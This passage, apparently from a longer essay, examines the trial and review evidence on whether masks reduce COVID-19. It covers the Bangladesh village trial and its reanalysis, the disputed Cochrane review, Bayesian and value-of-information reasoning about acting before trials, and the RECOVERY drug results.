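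These numbers apply only if each person's infection is independent of everyone else's. That isn't the case when researchers randomize whole villages, because neighbors infect one another and one outbreak can affect hundreds of participants. If each village has 570 adults, the average in the Bangladesh trial, and 0.2% of the variation in infection is between villages, the number of participants needed rises from 32,000 to about 68,000.

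Poor adherence also increases the number of people a trial needs. If only half of the people offered masks wear them, the difference between the groups is about half as large, and the trial needs roughly four times as many people.

### Why source control calls for whole communities

Like the commuter trial in the earlier example, the Danish trial could not detect source control, because masked and unmasked people mixed. The 3,030 people in the mask group were also only about one in 2,000 of Denmark's population, so even if their masks had stopped every particle they breathed out, the number of infections in the country would have barely changed.

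Researchers can study source control on a small scale by giving masks to sick people and counting infections among their contacts, as MacIntyre and colleagues did with 245 patients in Beijing. But this design misses infections spread by people who don't know they are infected, and those people were the main reason for asking everyone to wear masks in 2020. To include those infections, researchers have to raise mask use throughout some communities but not others, then compare the number of infections in the two groups.

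The comparison also fails if the communities mix too much. When people from one village shop in the next, infections spread between the two, and the control group gets some of the benefit of masks.

### Bangladesh

Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues ran the only trial that came close to this design on the scale required (*Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, 2022). They paired 600 rural villages by location and reported cases, then randomly chose one village in each pair for a mask campaign. Control villages were at least two kilometers from villages with the campaign.

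Staff handed out free masks at homes, markets and mosques. For eight weeks they stopped people without masks in public and asked them to wear masks, while imams and other local leaders set an example. Two hundred villages received surgical masks that filtered 95% of particles, and 100 received cloth masks that filtered 37%. The government had required masks since May 2020 but hardly enforced the rule in rural areas.

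Observers in plain clothes saw 13.3% of people wearing masks properly in the control villages and 42.3% in the villages with the campaign. They found no sign that masks made people careless. Slightly more people kept at least an arm's length from others in the campaign villages (29.2%) than in the control villages (24.1%), and there was no increase in the number of people out in public.

The main outcome, having both COVID-like symptoms and antibodies against the virus, was 9.5% less common in the villages with the campaign (relative risk 0.91, interval 0.82 to just under 1.00). The relative risk was 0.89 (0.78 to 1.00) with surgical masks and 0.94 (0.78 to 1.10) with cloth masks. These two intervals overlap almost entirely, and the cloth result is less precise partly because only half as many villages received cloth masks. The trial therefore does not establish the common claim that surgical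 masks work and cloth masks fail. Symptoms alone, without a blood test, fell in both the surgical-mask and the cloth-mask villages.

The results by age are harder to interpret. With surgical masks, the outcome fell by 23% among people aged 50 to 59 and by 35% among people aged 60 and over, but hardly at all among younger people. With cloth masks, it fell by 29% among people in their forties and rose by 8% among those over 60. There is no obvious reason why cloth would protect people at 45 but not at 65, and chance easily produces such patterns when the effect is modest and researchers divide participants into many subgroups. Only about 40% of people with symptoms agreed to a blood test. When the researchers filled in the missing results with an average, the reduction for surgical masks among the oldest group shrank to 30%, and cloth masks showed a significant benefit overall.

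The 9.5% reduction is the effect of the campaign, which persuaded about 29 more people in every 100 to wear a mask. In *A conversation with Jason Abaluck*, Abaluck warned against concluding that masks reduce COVID-19 by 10%. If the benefit grew in proportion to mask use, universal masking would cut infections by about a third compared with no masking, but this extrapolates far beyond the trial, in which most people still did not wear masks.

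It also assumes that the campaign worked only through masks, although people kept more distance too. Abaluck and colleagues replied that nobody kept their distance in the mosques, with or without the campaign, and that across villages, illness was linked to mask use but not to distancing. They admitted that the comparison across villages was observational.

The Danish and Bangladeshi results are compatible. Suppose a mask reduces what the wearer breathes in by 18%, the Danish estimate, and reduces what an infected wearer passes on by the same amount. Raising mask use from 13% to 42% would then cut the risk of infection in a typical contact by about 10%, close to what Abaluck and colleagues found in Bangladesh. The match may be a coincidence, since both trials have wide confidence intervals and the figure for what an infected wearer passes on is a guess. But it shows that the small effects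 in both trials could come from a mask that is moderately useful when everyone wears it.

### The reanalysis of the Bangladesh trial

In *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, Chikina, Pegden and Recht found that the trial had enrolled significantly more people in villages with the campaign than in control villages. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly equal in size. They attributed the imbalance to staff who knew which villages were getting masks and so may have enrolled people differently. The imbalance was about as large as the reported benefit, which was no longer statistically significant under simpler tests.

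In the published figures, 13,853 people in the control villages reported COVID-like symptoms, compared with 13,307 in the villages with the campaign, only 4% fewer. The rate was 11% lower, a larger difference, because the survey included about 8% more people in the villages with the campaign. The 11% figure is right if those extra people were like everyone else, but the true reduction is 4% if they would all have stayed healthy anyway. The true reduction may well lie between the two.

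Abaluck and colleagues had found part of this problem themselves. They reported that the villages with the campaign had too many 18- to 30-year-olds and suspected that families had passed off teenagers as adults to get more masks. The results held when they left that age group out. They also reported a second significance test, in which a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance about 7% of the time, narrowly missing the usual 5% cutoff.

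The power calculation would predict a borderline result. A trial needs about 175,000 people in each group to detect a fall from 0.76% to 0.68%, even before allowing for clustering. Abaluck and colleagues had somewhat fewer in their main analysis. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt the exact size of the benefit, and some reason to doubt that there was any, but it does not show that masks failed.

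### Guinea-Bissau

Nanque, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness*, divided part of Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau, into areas averaging 19 houses. In 90 of these areas, everyone aged ten or over received two cloth masks and advice on preventing infection. In the other 91, people received only the advice until the study ended.

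The odds ratio for COVID-like illness was 0.81, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.15. This is similar to the Danish result, but the extra masks are very unlikely to have caused it. The government already required masks, and about 40% of people wore one in public whether or not their area was given more. Giving out more masks raised the share of people wearing them by only three percentage points, and half of the wearers left their nose or mouth uncovered. Based on the Bangladesh result, three more wearers in every 100 people would reduce illness by about 1%, far less than the 19% seen in this trial.

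People in the control group were also more likely to report wearing medical masks, which probably filter better than the cloth masks in the trial. For much the same reasons, the trial doesn't show that cloth masks caused the higher number of deaths in the areas that received them, where 52 people died over four months, compared with 37 in the control areas. The confidence interval for deaths also included no effect.

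Nanque and colleagues had expected about 10% of people to fall ill. Only 1.6% reported an illness, partly because the interviewers often called more than seven months after enrollment, and people forget minor symptoms such as a cough. The areas were also so close together that their residents constantly mixed. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether cloth masks work. It suggests that handing out masks achieves little where the law already requires them and many people ignore it.

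### Norway

By 2023 most people in Norway had stopped wearing masks, so a trial could again have an unmasked control group. Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues (2024), in *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces*, asked half their participants to wear surgical masks in places such as shops and public transport for two weeks, and the other half not to. The share who reported symptoms of a respiratory infection was 3.2 percentage points lower in the mask group, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.2.

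This smaller trial gave a clearer result than the Danish one because coughs and sore throats are much more common than COVID-19. Detecting a fall from 12% to 9% requires only about 1,600 people in each group. If the researchers had counted only confirmed infections, and 1% of people had caught one, they would have needed about 22,000 in each group to detect a cut of a quarter. They also looked for COVID-19 separately but found too few cases to tell whether masks made a difference. The odds ratio for self-reported COVID-19 was 1.07, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.98.

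Counting symptoms can bias a trial because participants decide whether a tickle in the throat is worth reporting, and they know whether they wore a mask. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, used the trial as an example. They suggested that people who felt protected might be less likely to attribute vague symptoms to an infection, and pointed out that the benefit was largest among participants who already believed in masks. If one in four masked people with symptoms failed to report them, that would explain the whole difference.

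More people also dropped out of the mask group (20.7%) than the control group (13.7%), according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*. This is a less serious problem, because the dropouts could account for the result only if about half of the extra ones had fallen ill, four times the rate in the control group.

Solberg and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of self-reports. They added that masked participants may have avoided public places, or that other people may have kept away from them (BMJ Group, 2024). Reviewers at Rethinking Clinical Trials suggested using health registries or compulsory laboratory tests in future trials. That would remove most of the bias, but it would again require a very large trial.

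### Limits that more participants would not remove

Trial researchers usually try to keep participants from knowing which treatment they got. This is nearly impossible with masks, because a fake mask that looks real but filters nothing would be hard to make and easy to spot. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, listed this among about a dozen difficulties with mask trials. They also noted that measuring source control means collecting data on many people who received no mask and may not have agreed to take part. Some researchers consider it unethical to ask people at very high risk to go without a mask, so trials may leave out the people with the most to gain.

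The results of mask trials also reflect when and where they were run. The Danish participants lived under partial lockdown, with cafés and restaurants closed for most of the trial. In the Bangladeshi villages, people mostly gathered outdoors, and the Alpha variant was the main strain in circulation. Abaluck and colleagues could not say how well their result would hold for Delta, which spread more easily.

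Halperin, Doron and colleagues (2024) argued in *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections* that some of these difficulties hardly matter to a government, because a mandate that does not reduce infections cannot be justified, whether masks fail or people fail to wear them. Several of them had strongly supported masks early in the pandemic, but they now concluded that the trials showed no benefit from masks among the public. Their test of a mandate is fair, but the trials did not show that mandates fail. Bangladesh and Guinea-Bissau both had mandates in force in every community, so the researchers tested what free masks and promotion added to a poorly enforced rule. "No benefit" is also too strong, since the Bangladesh trial found a borderline reduction.

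Researchers are still pursuing better trials. *Understanding and addressing the obstacles to a trial of face masks* (2026), a feasibility study for a trial in schools, identified poor adherence as one of the biggest weaknesses of the existing evidence.

### What a government would have learned by waiting

A minister who decided in April 2020 to wait for a trial would have waited until 18 November for the Danish one to be published. By then the CDC and the WHO had recommended masks, and England had required them in shops for almost four months. Denmark itself had made them compulsory on public transport on 22 August, according to *Occupational risk of COVID-19 across pandemic waves*.

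The Danish trial would have taught the minister very little. Its estimate of 0.82 and the interval around it were almost the same as those from the earlier pooled influenza trials, which gave 0.78 (0.51 to 1.20). Studying the right virus was a real gain, but the trial left almost the same uncertainty about whether masks protect the wearer and provided no evidence about source control.

The minister would have had to wait for evidence on whole communities until the second half of 2021, when Abaluck and colleagues wrote up the Bangladesh trial. By then many countries had been vaccinating people for months.

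The fieldwork in Bangladesh took about four and a half months, from the first masks to the last blood samples. At that pace, a government that began a similar trial in mid-April 2020 would have finished collecting data around the start of September. That estimate is optimistic, because Abaluck and colleagues ran two pilot studies first, and in April 2020 nobody could have bought enough surgical masks for hundreds of villages without taking them from hospitals. Results in the autumn would have come too late for the decisions of April to July, but in time for the winter, when infections rose again in Europe.

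The most useful lesson from such a trial might have been how to get people to wear masks. Before releasing their results, Abaluck and colleagues asked policymakers and experts, including some at the WHO and the World Bank, to predict what would work. Most expected text messages, verbal promises and rewards to increase mask use, and thought that reminding people in person would add nothing. In the trial, the messages, promises and rewards made no detectable difference. Only one of the pilots included reminders in person, and by comparing the pilots, the researchers estimated that these reminders produced about two-thirds of the increase in mask use. Assuming that deaths fall in proportion to infections, they estimated that the whole campaign cost between $10,000 and $52,000 for each life saved. Most of that money paid for the people who gave the reminders.

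## Why reviewers of the same studies still disagree

Reviews of the mask trials did not settle the dispute, though combining trials can sometimes settle what single trials cannot. In January 2023 a team led by Tom Jefferson concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to respiratory infections. In 2024 a team led by Trisha Greenhalgh concluded that masks reduce transmission if people wear them correctly and consistently. The two teams worked from largely the same trials, and Jefferson and Greenhalgh had been on opposite sides since the spring of 2020.

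### Two reviews

Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) wrote *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* for Cochrane, an international nonprofit whose systematic reviews many doctors treat as definitive. They included only randomized trials and found 78 that tested measures such as hand washing, distancing and masks. Twelve compared medical masks with no masks, ten in the community and two among health workers.

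| Outcome | Trials pooled | Participants | Relative risk (95% interval) | Cases per 1,000 people without and with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like or COVID-like illness | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) | 160 and 152 |
| Infection confirmed in a laboratory | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) | 40 and 40 |

The reviewers rated the certainty of both results as moderate, the second-highest GRADE level. That is generous for confirmed infections, where the interval runs from a 28% reduction to a 42% increase. They were more cautious in their conclusions, writing that the effects of masks were uncertain and that the high risk of bias in the trials and the low use of masks made it difficult to draw firm conclusions. A reader could therefore quote the review to support either "probably little or no difference" or "we don't know".

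*Masks and respirators for prevention of respiratory infections* (Greenhalgh, MacIntyre and colleagues, 2024) is a narrative review, in which reviewers select and interpret studies to explain a subject, without a systematic review's fixed rules for what to include. The reviewers drew on more than 100 published reviews and selected primary studies, and also pooled the trials again. They found that masks protect more the more people wear them, that respirators work better than medical or cloth masks, and that mandates reduce transmission overall. Masks do little harm to most people, they found, though some patients may need exemptions and deaf people are at a disadvantage when others wear masks. For influenza-like or COVID-like illness, the pooled trials gave a relative risk of 0.89, with an interval from 0.87 to 0.91.

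The two conclusions can both be true, because Greenhalgh and colleagues wrote about masks that people wear properly, whereas most of the trials in Jefferson's review tested the effect of asking people to wear masks.

### "Masks don't work"

That distinction soon disappeared from the public debate. The *New York Times* columnist Bret Stephens wrote about the Cochrane review under the headline "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing" and demanded an apology from experts who had supported masks, according to Scientific American. Many websites and social media users also took the review to show that masks are ineffective, according to Science Feedback's *Multiple studies show face masks reduce spread of COVID-19*.

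Jefferson encouraged this reading. He told the journalist Maryanne Demasi that there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference, and added, "Full stop." The remark, which Stephens quoted in his column, went well beyond the review, in which Jefferson and his co-authors called for large, well-designed trials because the existing ones had not settled the question.

In March 2023 Karla Soares-Weiser, the editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called the claim that masks don't work "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation" (Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023)). She said the reviewers had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. They could not tell whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. She gave the example of the Bangladesh trial, where most people in the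 campaign villages still did not wear masks. She apologized for the wording of the plain-language summary and said Cochrane and the reviewers were discussing changes to it and to the abstract.

In June 2024, Cochrane announced that it no longer sought the changes, because they would not affect the review's scientific integrity. The abstract therefore still says that "wearing masks" probably makes little or no difference, the wording that had caused the confusion. Soares-Weiser had said the review could not answer that question, and her reading fits the trials better.

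### How pooling can change the answer

The estimates of 0.95 and 0.89 are close, but only the interval for 0.95 includes 1. Hilda Bastian, one of the founders of Cochrane, compared the two calculations trial by trial in PLOS Blogs' *What a New Review Reveals About the Mask Effectiveness Debate*. Jefferson and colleagues pooled nine trials of illness with symptoms and Greenhalgh and colleagues pooled six, with only five trials in common. For example, Greenhalgh's team analyzed trials of source control separately, while Jefferson's team pooled them with the others.

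Bastian suspected that most of the gap came from an influenza trial among students that only Greenhalgh's team had pooled. The trial's researchers had assigned just three clusters of residences to three groups, which Jefferson and colleagues did not consider proper randomization. Bastian found it odd that they left the trial out of their pooled result, since they had still counted it among their randomized trials and had pooled it in a 2020 draft. Reviewers usually calculate the result with and without a doubtful trial and report both.

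The numbers suggest a different explanation, however. Greenhalgh and colleagues' pooled result, 0.89 (0.87 to 0.91), is the same as the figure they used for the Bangladesh trial alone, so the other five trials hardly affected it. Their interval for Bangladesh is much too narrow. The trial's published counts give that interval only if each villager is treated as independently assigned, but the researchers assigned whole villages. Jefferson and colleagues used a more realistic interval for the same trial, 0.81 to 0.94.

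Even with that interval, the answer depends on how reviewers weight the trials. Take Jefferson and colleagues' own figures for the five trials that both teams pooled:

- If precision alone determines the weights, the relative risk is 0.89, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.96, which is a significant reduction.
- If the reviewers assume that the true effect varies from trial to trial, smaller trials get more weight. The relative risk is then 0.93, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.06, which is not significant.

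The second assumption is more plausible for trials that range from German households to Bangladeshi villages. But the headline conclusion about whether masks work depends here on which assumption reviewers choose, and it should not.

Other reviewers who pooled only trials have read them more favorably than Jefferson did. *Face masks to prevent transmission of respiratory infections* examined 18 trials and concluded that masks could reduce infections among adults and in community settings, though results varied widely between studies. The review wrongly included one study in part of its analysis. According to a *Correction* (2025), rerunning another part without that study did not change the conclusions.

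Reviewers also disagree about how large an effect has to be to matter. Bastian thought an 11% reduction could make a real difference to public health, especially over time. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness*, a skeptical review, called the 6 to 15% reduction reported in an earlier analysis "unimpressive". More trials would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much a modest reduction in infections matters.

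### What to do with the other 270 studies

*Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2026) reports about 300 primary studies of whether masks work, of which 26 were randomized trials. A reviewer who admits only trials therefore excludes more than nine-tenths of the studies. The paper also reports 66 systematic reviews, whose conclusions varied widely.

The Royal Society's 2023 report on measures against COVID-19 drew on a review that included observational studies. *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* covered 75 studies, only four of them randomized. Infections were lower with masks in 39 of 47 studies, and lower with mandates in 16 of 18. The reviewers concluded that masks and mandates generally reduced transmission in the populations studied. They also judged 91% of the observational studies to be at critical risk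 of bias in at least one respect, often because the researchers had not separated the effect of masks from that of other measures.

That flaw makes the count much less impressive, because adding up studies that share it does not show which measure worked.

Halperin and colleagues, whose 2024 review found no convincing benefit, gave two good examples of how observational studies can mislead. In a CDC survey, people who tested negative for the virus reported wearing masks more than people who tested positive. But cautious people may wear masks and also get tested when they have little reason to suspect infection, so more of their tests come back negative. The survey also had a response rate of only about 10%. In a study of schools, researchers counted an infection as caught in school only if the pupil had been exposed to someone without a mask. Schools that required masks would therefore have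 recorded fewer such infections even if masks did nothing.

Halperin and colleagues concluded that governments should not impose mandates in future epidemics unless robust new evidence shows that masks work. They said that if 12 trials of any other medical treatment had shown no significant effect, few experts would turn to observational studies. They also argued that the pooled trials should have detected some effect if masks were nearly as effective as many people assume. This counts against large effects, but an interval that starts at 0.84 is still compatible with a reduction of up to 16%.

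Pearce and Vandenbroucke defended the broader approach, in which reviewers consider all reasonably cogent evidence, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer does when it combines human, animal and laboratory studies to decide whether something causes cancer. They recommended triangulation, which means comparing studies whose biases probably run in different directions. If such studies agree, a shared bias is an unlikely explanation. They contrasted this with scoring systems, in which reviewers may give an observational study a low score for its design and then exclude it, regardless of what it could add to other studies.

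Comparing types of studies with different biases is useful here, though it favors the Royal Society's reading less than the raw count does. Observational studies probably make masks look better than they are, because careful people are more likely to wear them and governments introduce mask rules along with other restrictions. Most trials probably understate what masks can do, because many participants leave them off and researchers often measure only protection for the wearer. The true effect may well lie between the two, which would mean a modest benefit. But people who know they are wearing a mask may report fewer symptoms, so some trials may overstate the benefit.

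Greenhalgh and colleagues found that many review teams assessed how much bias a study might have, often with a standard checklist, but not whether that bias made masks look better or worse. Many teams also lacked expertise in masks, review methods or both. Greenhalgh was judging her opponents' and allies' work, but this criticism applies equally to reviews that favor masks.

### An association and a mechanism

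Some philosophers think the disagreement stems from a more basic one about what it takes to establish a cause. Evidential Pluralism is the view that a causal claim needs both an association, meaning that the supposed cause and effect go together, and a mechanism that explains the association. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) described how reviewers can test for both in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* Trials and observational studies test for the association. To test for the mechanism, researchers predict its main features, such as fabric catching particles, and check whether those features are present.

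Under this view, mechanistic evidence can also count against a treatment. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill designed an early randomized trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. He did not think the trial's good results were enough to establish that the drug worked, because researchers knew that bacteria could become resistant to it.

Knowing the mechanism can also explain why trials get different results. In some hospital trials, staff wore respirators only near patients known to be infectious, and did no better than staff in surgical masks. In two trials in China, staff wore respirators throughout their shifts and were better protected. *Mechanisms Matter*, a study of how to use evidence about mechanisms in reviews, discussed one trial that compared both ways of wearing them. Occasional use can protect staff only if they recognize every risky moment, which is hard when people without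 symptoms spread the virus and fine particles drift around a room. *Yes, masks reduce the risk of spreading COVID*, a defense of masks in The Conversation, used this difference to argue that reviewers should not pool the two kinds of trial. Halperin and colleagues, on the other side, also accepted that continuous use might explain the better results.

GRADE panels do not raise or lower their certainty because a mechanism is plausible, since people can easily disagree about how plausible it is. In a November 2025 protocol, Greenhalgh and colleagues proposed an alternative, which they called a "systematic review+". They planned to combine both kinds of evidence using Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. This would give an estimate of how well masks work and show how confident people should be in it. They also hoped the calculation would show which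 new studies would be most useful.

Team members' 2026 papers were mainly about method. They included the analysis of 66 reviews and the defense of Evidential Pluralism. The defense used a pilot version of such a review, on mask mandates, as an example.

### From a filter to an estimate

A simplified calculation shows how the Bayesian approach works. Suppose a mask stops 80% of particles in a laboratory but only 40% when someone wears it, because half the air leaks around the edges. Suppose also that people who are asked to wear it do so during half of the contacts in which they might be infected. Asking them then reduces the particles they inhale during those contacts by 20%. If infections fall in proportion, the relative risk is 0.80.

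This is the prior, the estimate before anyone looks at the trials. Each step is uncertain, so suppose the analyst is 95% sure the true value lies between 0.60 and 1.07. The trials of confirmed infection give 1.01, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42.

The analyst combines the two on a logarithmic scale, where halving a risk and doubling it are equally far from no effect. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the logarithms of the two estimates, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ their standard errors, which are larger for less certain estimates. The new estimate is

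*m* = (*m*₀ ÷ *s*₀² + *m*₁ ÷ *s*₁²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*₀² + 1 ÷ *s*₁²).

Here *m*₀ is −0.223, *s*₀ is 0.15, *m*₁ is 0.010 and *s*₁ is 0.173. The formula gives −0.123, which is a relative risk of 0.88, with a 95% range from 0.71 to 1.10. The probability that masks help at all falls from 93% to 86%. The trials found almost no effect, but they are imprecise, so they move the estimate a little less than halfway toward their result.

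The result depends on the prior. The table adds a doubter, who expects masks to have little effect, good or bad, and an enthusiast, who is sure, based on laboratory tests, that masks cut infections roughly in half. The last two columns are separate calculations because the two sets of trials overlap.

| Analyst | Prior | After the trials of confirmed infection (1.01) | After the trials of symptoms (0.95) |
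|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the chain above | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.10) | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.04) |
| Doubter | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.19) | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.08) |
| Enthusiast | 0.50 (0.41 to 0.61) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) | 0.78 (0.70 to 0.87) |

The first two analysts began 20 percentage points apart. After seeing the more precise symptom trials, they are about four points apart and agree that the effect is probably small. They can still disagree about whether masks help, but each can see that this comes from their different priors.

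The enthusiast's result of 0.78 is a warning sign because it lies outside both the enthusiast's own prior range and the interval from the trials. When laboratory and trial results disagree this much, averaging them makes little sense. The analyst should look for the mistake, which here is probably in extrapolating from a filter in a laboratory to people in a city.

### Which mechanisms count

Critics of pluralism think such mistakes are hard to avoid. Jones and colleagues quoted the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who warned that accounts of mechanisms usually seem complete when they aren't. A mask can filter well and still do little to reduce infections across a population. Halperin and colleagues pointed out that people caught the virus mostly from family, friends and roommates, in places where mandates did not apply. If masks cover only a tenth of the contacts that spread the virus, instead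 of half, the reduction in the example falls from 20% to 4%, even though the filter works equally well.

Many medical practices have seemed plausible and then failed. Doctors once had plausible reasons to bleed patients, to lay babies on their stomachs to sleep, and to prescribe the heart drugs that turned out to kill people in CAST. More recently, the US Food and Drug Administration gave aducanumab accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence, and its maker later abandoned it.

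Believing in the wrong mechanism can also determine what evidence people collect. Greenhalgh described London's 1854 cholera outbreak, when health officials believed the disease spread through foul air. They investigated smells, ventilation and the cleanliness of houses, but did not ask which water pump the victims had used. They then reported insufficient evidence for John Snow's theory that cholera spread through water. Greenhalgh told the story to show that data always depend on theory, but it also shows the danger of being too sure of a mechanism.

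Reviewers who weigh mechanisms also have to make more judgments, which gives them more chances to reach the conclusion they prefer. In 2020 each side emphasized the mechanisms that suited it, such as filtration by the mask or carelessness in its wearer. Some critics of this approach prefer a simple rule, such as requiring two positive trials, because a company or an advocate would find it harder to manipulate.

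Jones and colleagues replied that mechanistic studies come in many designs, including randomized trials, so it makes no sense to rank them all as low quality. Reviewers can check them for bias as they do other studies. Laboratory studies and comparisons of patients also tend to have different biases, so one kind can expose errors in the other. Finally, pluralists require a mechanism as well as an association, which makes it harder to establish that a treatment works.

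The last reply largely answers the CAST example. Before that trial, doctors had a mechanism but no good evidence that patients who took the drugs lived longer, so a pluralist would not have considered the benefit established. The critics' simple rules also require more judgment than they appear to, as the disputed student trial in the Cochrane review shows.

Jones and colleagues also argued that reviewers have less opportunity to pick favorable studies if they include all the relevant ones. But the mask protocol does not require this. Because there are hundreds of studies, Greenhalgh and colleagues planned to select a varied sample of those they considered most informative, starting from the studies in Greenhalgh's own 2024 review. Two reviewers would choose independently, which gives some protection against biased selection. It would be better to also have someone who doubts that masks work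 choose a second sample, and to see whether the answer changes.

The pluralists' demand for both kinds of evidence also applies to masks. The evidence that masks filter particles is strong, but the evidence that wearing them lowers infections comes from trials with borderline results and observational studies with serious flaws. In the protocol, Greenhalgh and colleagues described the 2024 review's conclusion as "strong, consistent and definitive" evidence that masks work. By the pluralists' standard, it is reasonable to believe that masks probably help, but the evidence is not definitive.

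## When to act first and when to wait for a trial

A government that thinks masks probably help can recommend them at once or test them first. The break-even rule compares a measure's benefits with its cost but ignores time, so it does not settle this choice. Economists approach the choice through the value of information, the improvement a decision-maker can expect from gathering more evidence first.

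### A model of the choice

Suppose a government could use a measure for 24 months. The measure costs 1 unit a month and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it brings benefits worth 5 units a month. A six-month trial would show for certain whether it does. The government has three options:

- Act at once and never test. The expected benefit is 2.5 units a month, or 1.5 after the cost, which comes to 36 units over 24 months.
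- Wait for the trial, and adopt the measure only if it works. This gives a 50% chance of gaining 4 units a month for the remaining 18 months, which is also worth 36.
- Cover half the population during the trial, then everyone or no one. The months of half coverage bring 4.5 units, and the remaining 18 months bring 36, as with waiting. The total is 40.5.

The results change if the trial takes longer or the measure costs more.

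| Situation | Act at once | Wait for the trial | Cover half while testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 a month, six-month trial | 36 | 36 | 40.5 |
| Cost of 1 a month, one-year trial | 36 | 24 | 33 |
| Cost of 3 a month, six-month trial | −12 | 18 | 16.5 |

If the trial takes a year, acting at once becomes the best option because waiting gives up so much benefit. If the measure costs 3 a month, its expected benefit before a trial is less than its cost, so the government does best to wait.

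The general rule uses five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the measure works, *b* its monthly benefit if it does, *c* its monthly cost, *T* the number of months the decision covers and *t* the length of the trial. Waiting beats acting at once if

(1 − *p*) × *c* × (*T* − *t*) > (*p* × *b* − *c*) × *t*.

The left side is what the trial can save, which is the cost of using the measure for the rest of the period multiplied by the chance that it is worthless. The right side is the net benefit the government can expect to lose while the trial runs. In the top row of the table both sides are 9. The one-year trial makes them 6 and 18, and the higher cost makes them 27 and −3. Waiting is therefore better when the trial is quick, the decision will last a long time, and the measure is expensive or unlikely to work.

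Applying the measure to half the population is better than waiting whenever the measure passes the break-even rule. It need not interfere with the trial, which requires one group with the measure and one without it. In the example with a cost of 1, it is also better than acting at once if the trial's result arrives within 9.6 months. The two camps in the mask dispute argued mostly about whether to act or wait, but often neither is the best option.

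The model also sets an upper limit on the value of evidence. If the government knew on the first day whether the measure works, its expected gain would be 48 units, 12 more than from acting without evidence. A trial is therefore not worth running if the combined loss from its expense and delay exceeds 12 units. If the measure costs 3 units a month, the limit rises to 24 units, because without evidence the government would do best not to adopt the measure, and it would gain nothing.

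### Where the model is too simple

The model spreads the benefit evenly over 24 months, but infections compound in a growing epidemic, so the early months matter most. If half of the benefit falls in the first six months and the total stays the same, acting at once still yields 36 units, but waiting yields only 21 and covering half yields 33. This is why mask advocates warned that proof would come too late.

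But 24 months is too short a period for measuring the value of knowledge that will still be useful in the next pandemic. Over 60 months, with the original cost and a six-month trial, acting at once yields 90 units, waiting yields 108, and covering half yields 112.5. This supports the trial advocates' complaint about the 2010s, when a large influenza trial could have guided decisions for many winters.

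The least realistic assumption is that the trial gives a certain answer. The Danish mask trial had about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a 15% cut in infections. Suppose the trial in the model is equally weak, and has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit from a measure that does nothing. If it shows no significant benefit, the probability that the measure works falls only from 50% to 47%. That is still above the 20% break-even point, so the government should adopt the measure anyway. It would also adopt the measure after a good result, so the trial has no value for this decision. The trial would need statistical power of at least 76% for a disappointing result to justify dropping the measure.

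A government that insists on a significant result from such a weak trial can expect about 4 units, compared with 36 from acting at once, because it will usually reject a measure that works.

The model also assumes that the measure works fully or not at all, that it does no harm beyond its cost, that half coverage brings half the benefit, and that the trial is free. Finally, it assumes that officials will drop a measure that fails. If they would keep a mask rule whatever the result, as some trial advocates feared, the trial could not improve their decision.

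### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

Researchers tested drugs against COVID-19 far faster than they tested masks. On 28 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized hospitals to give the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to COVID-19 patients who could not join a trial. The evidence for using the drug came from laboratory results and a few small studies.

The case for acting before a trial was weaker for hydroxychloroquine than for cloth masks. The drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, and people with lupus, many of whom take it regularly, soon had trouble getting it. Most drugs that look promising in a laboratory fail in patients. If the chance of success is 10% instead of 50%, and a trial takes three months, the model gives −12 units for acting at once and 8.4 for waiting.

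Nine days before the authorization, researchers at Oxford had enrolled the first patient in RECOVERY, a randomized trial of several drugs in British hospitals. They assigned each patient by chance to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the drugs, so all the drugs could share one comparison group. By the end of June they had announced three results. The death rates here are from the later full reports.

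| Drug | Announced | Deaths within 28 days, with the drug and with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 5 June 2020 | 27.0% and 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone | 16 June 2020 | 22.9% and 25.7% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 29 June 2020 | 23% and 22% |

The confidence interval for hydroxychloroquine ran from a 3% reduction in the death rate to a 23% increase, so a useful benefit in hospital patients was unlikely. The FDA withdrew its authorization of the drug on 15 June.

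Caution had been the mistake with dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Steroids reduce inflammation but can also weaken the body's defenses against a virus, and WHO had advised against using them routinely. In the RECOVERY trial, 29.3% of patients on ventilators died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. Among patients who needed no oxygen, somewhat more died with the drug (17.8%, compared with 14.0%), though chance could explain that difference. Doctors could hardly have learned from experience alone which patients to treat.

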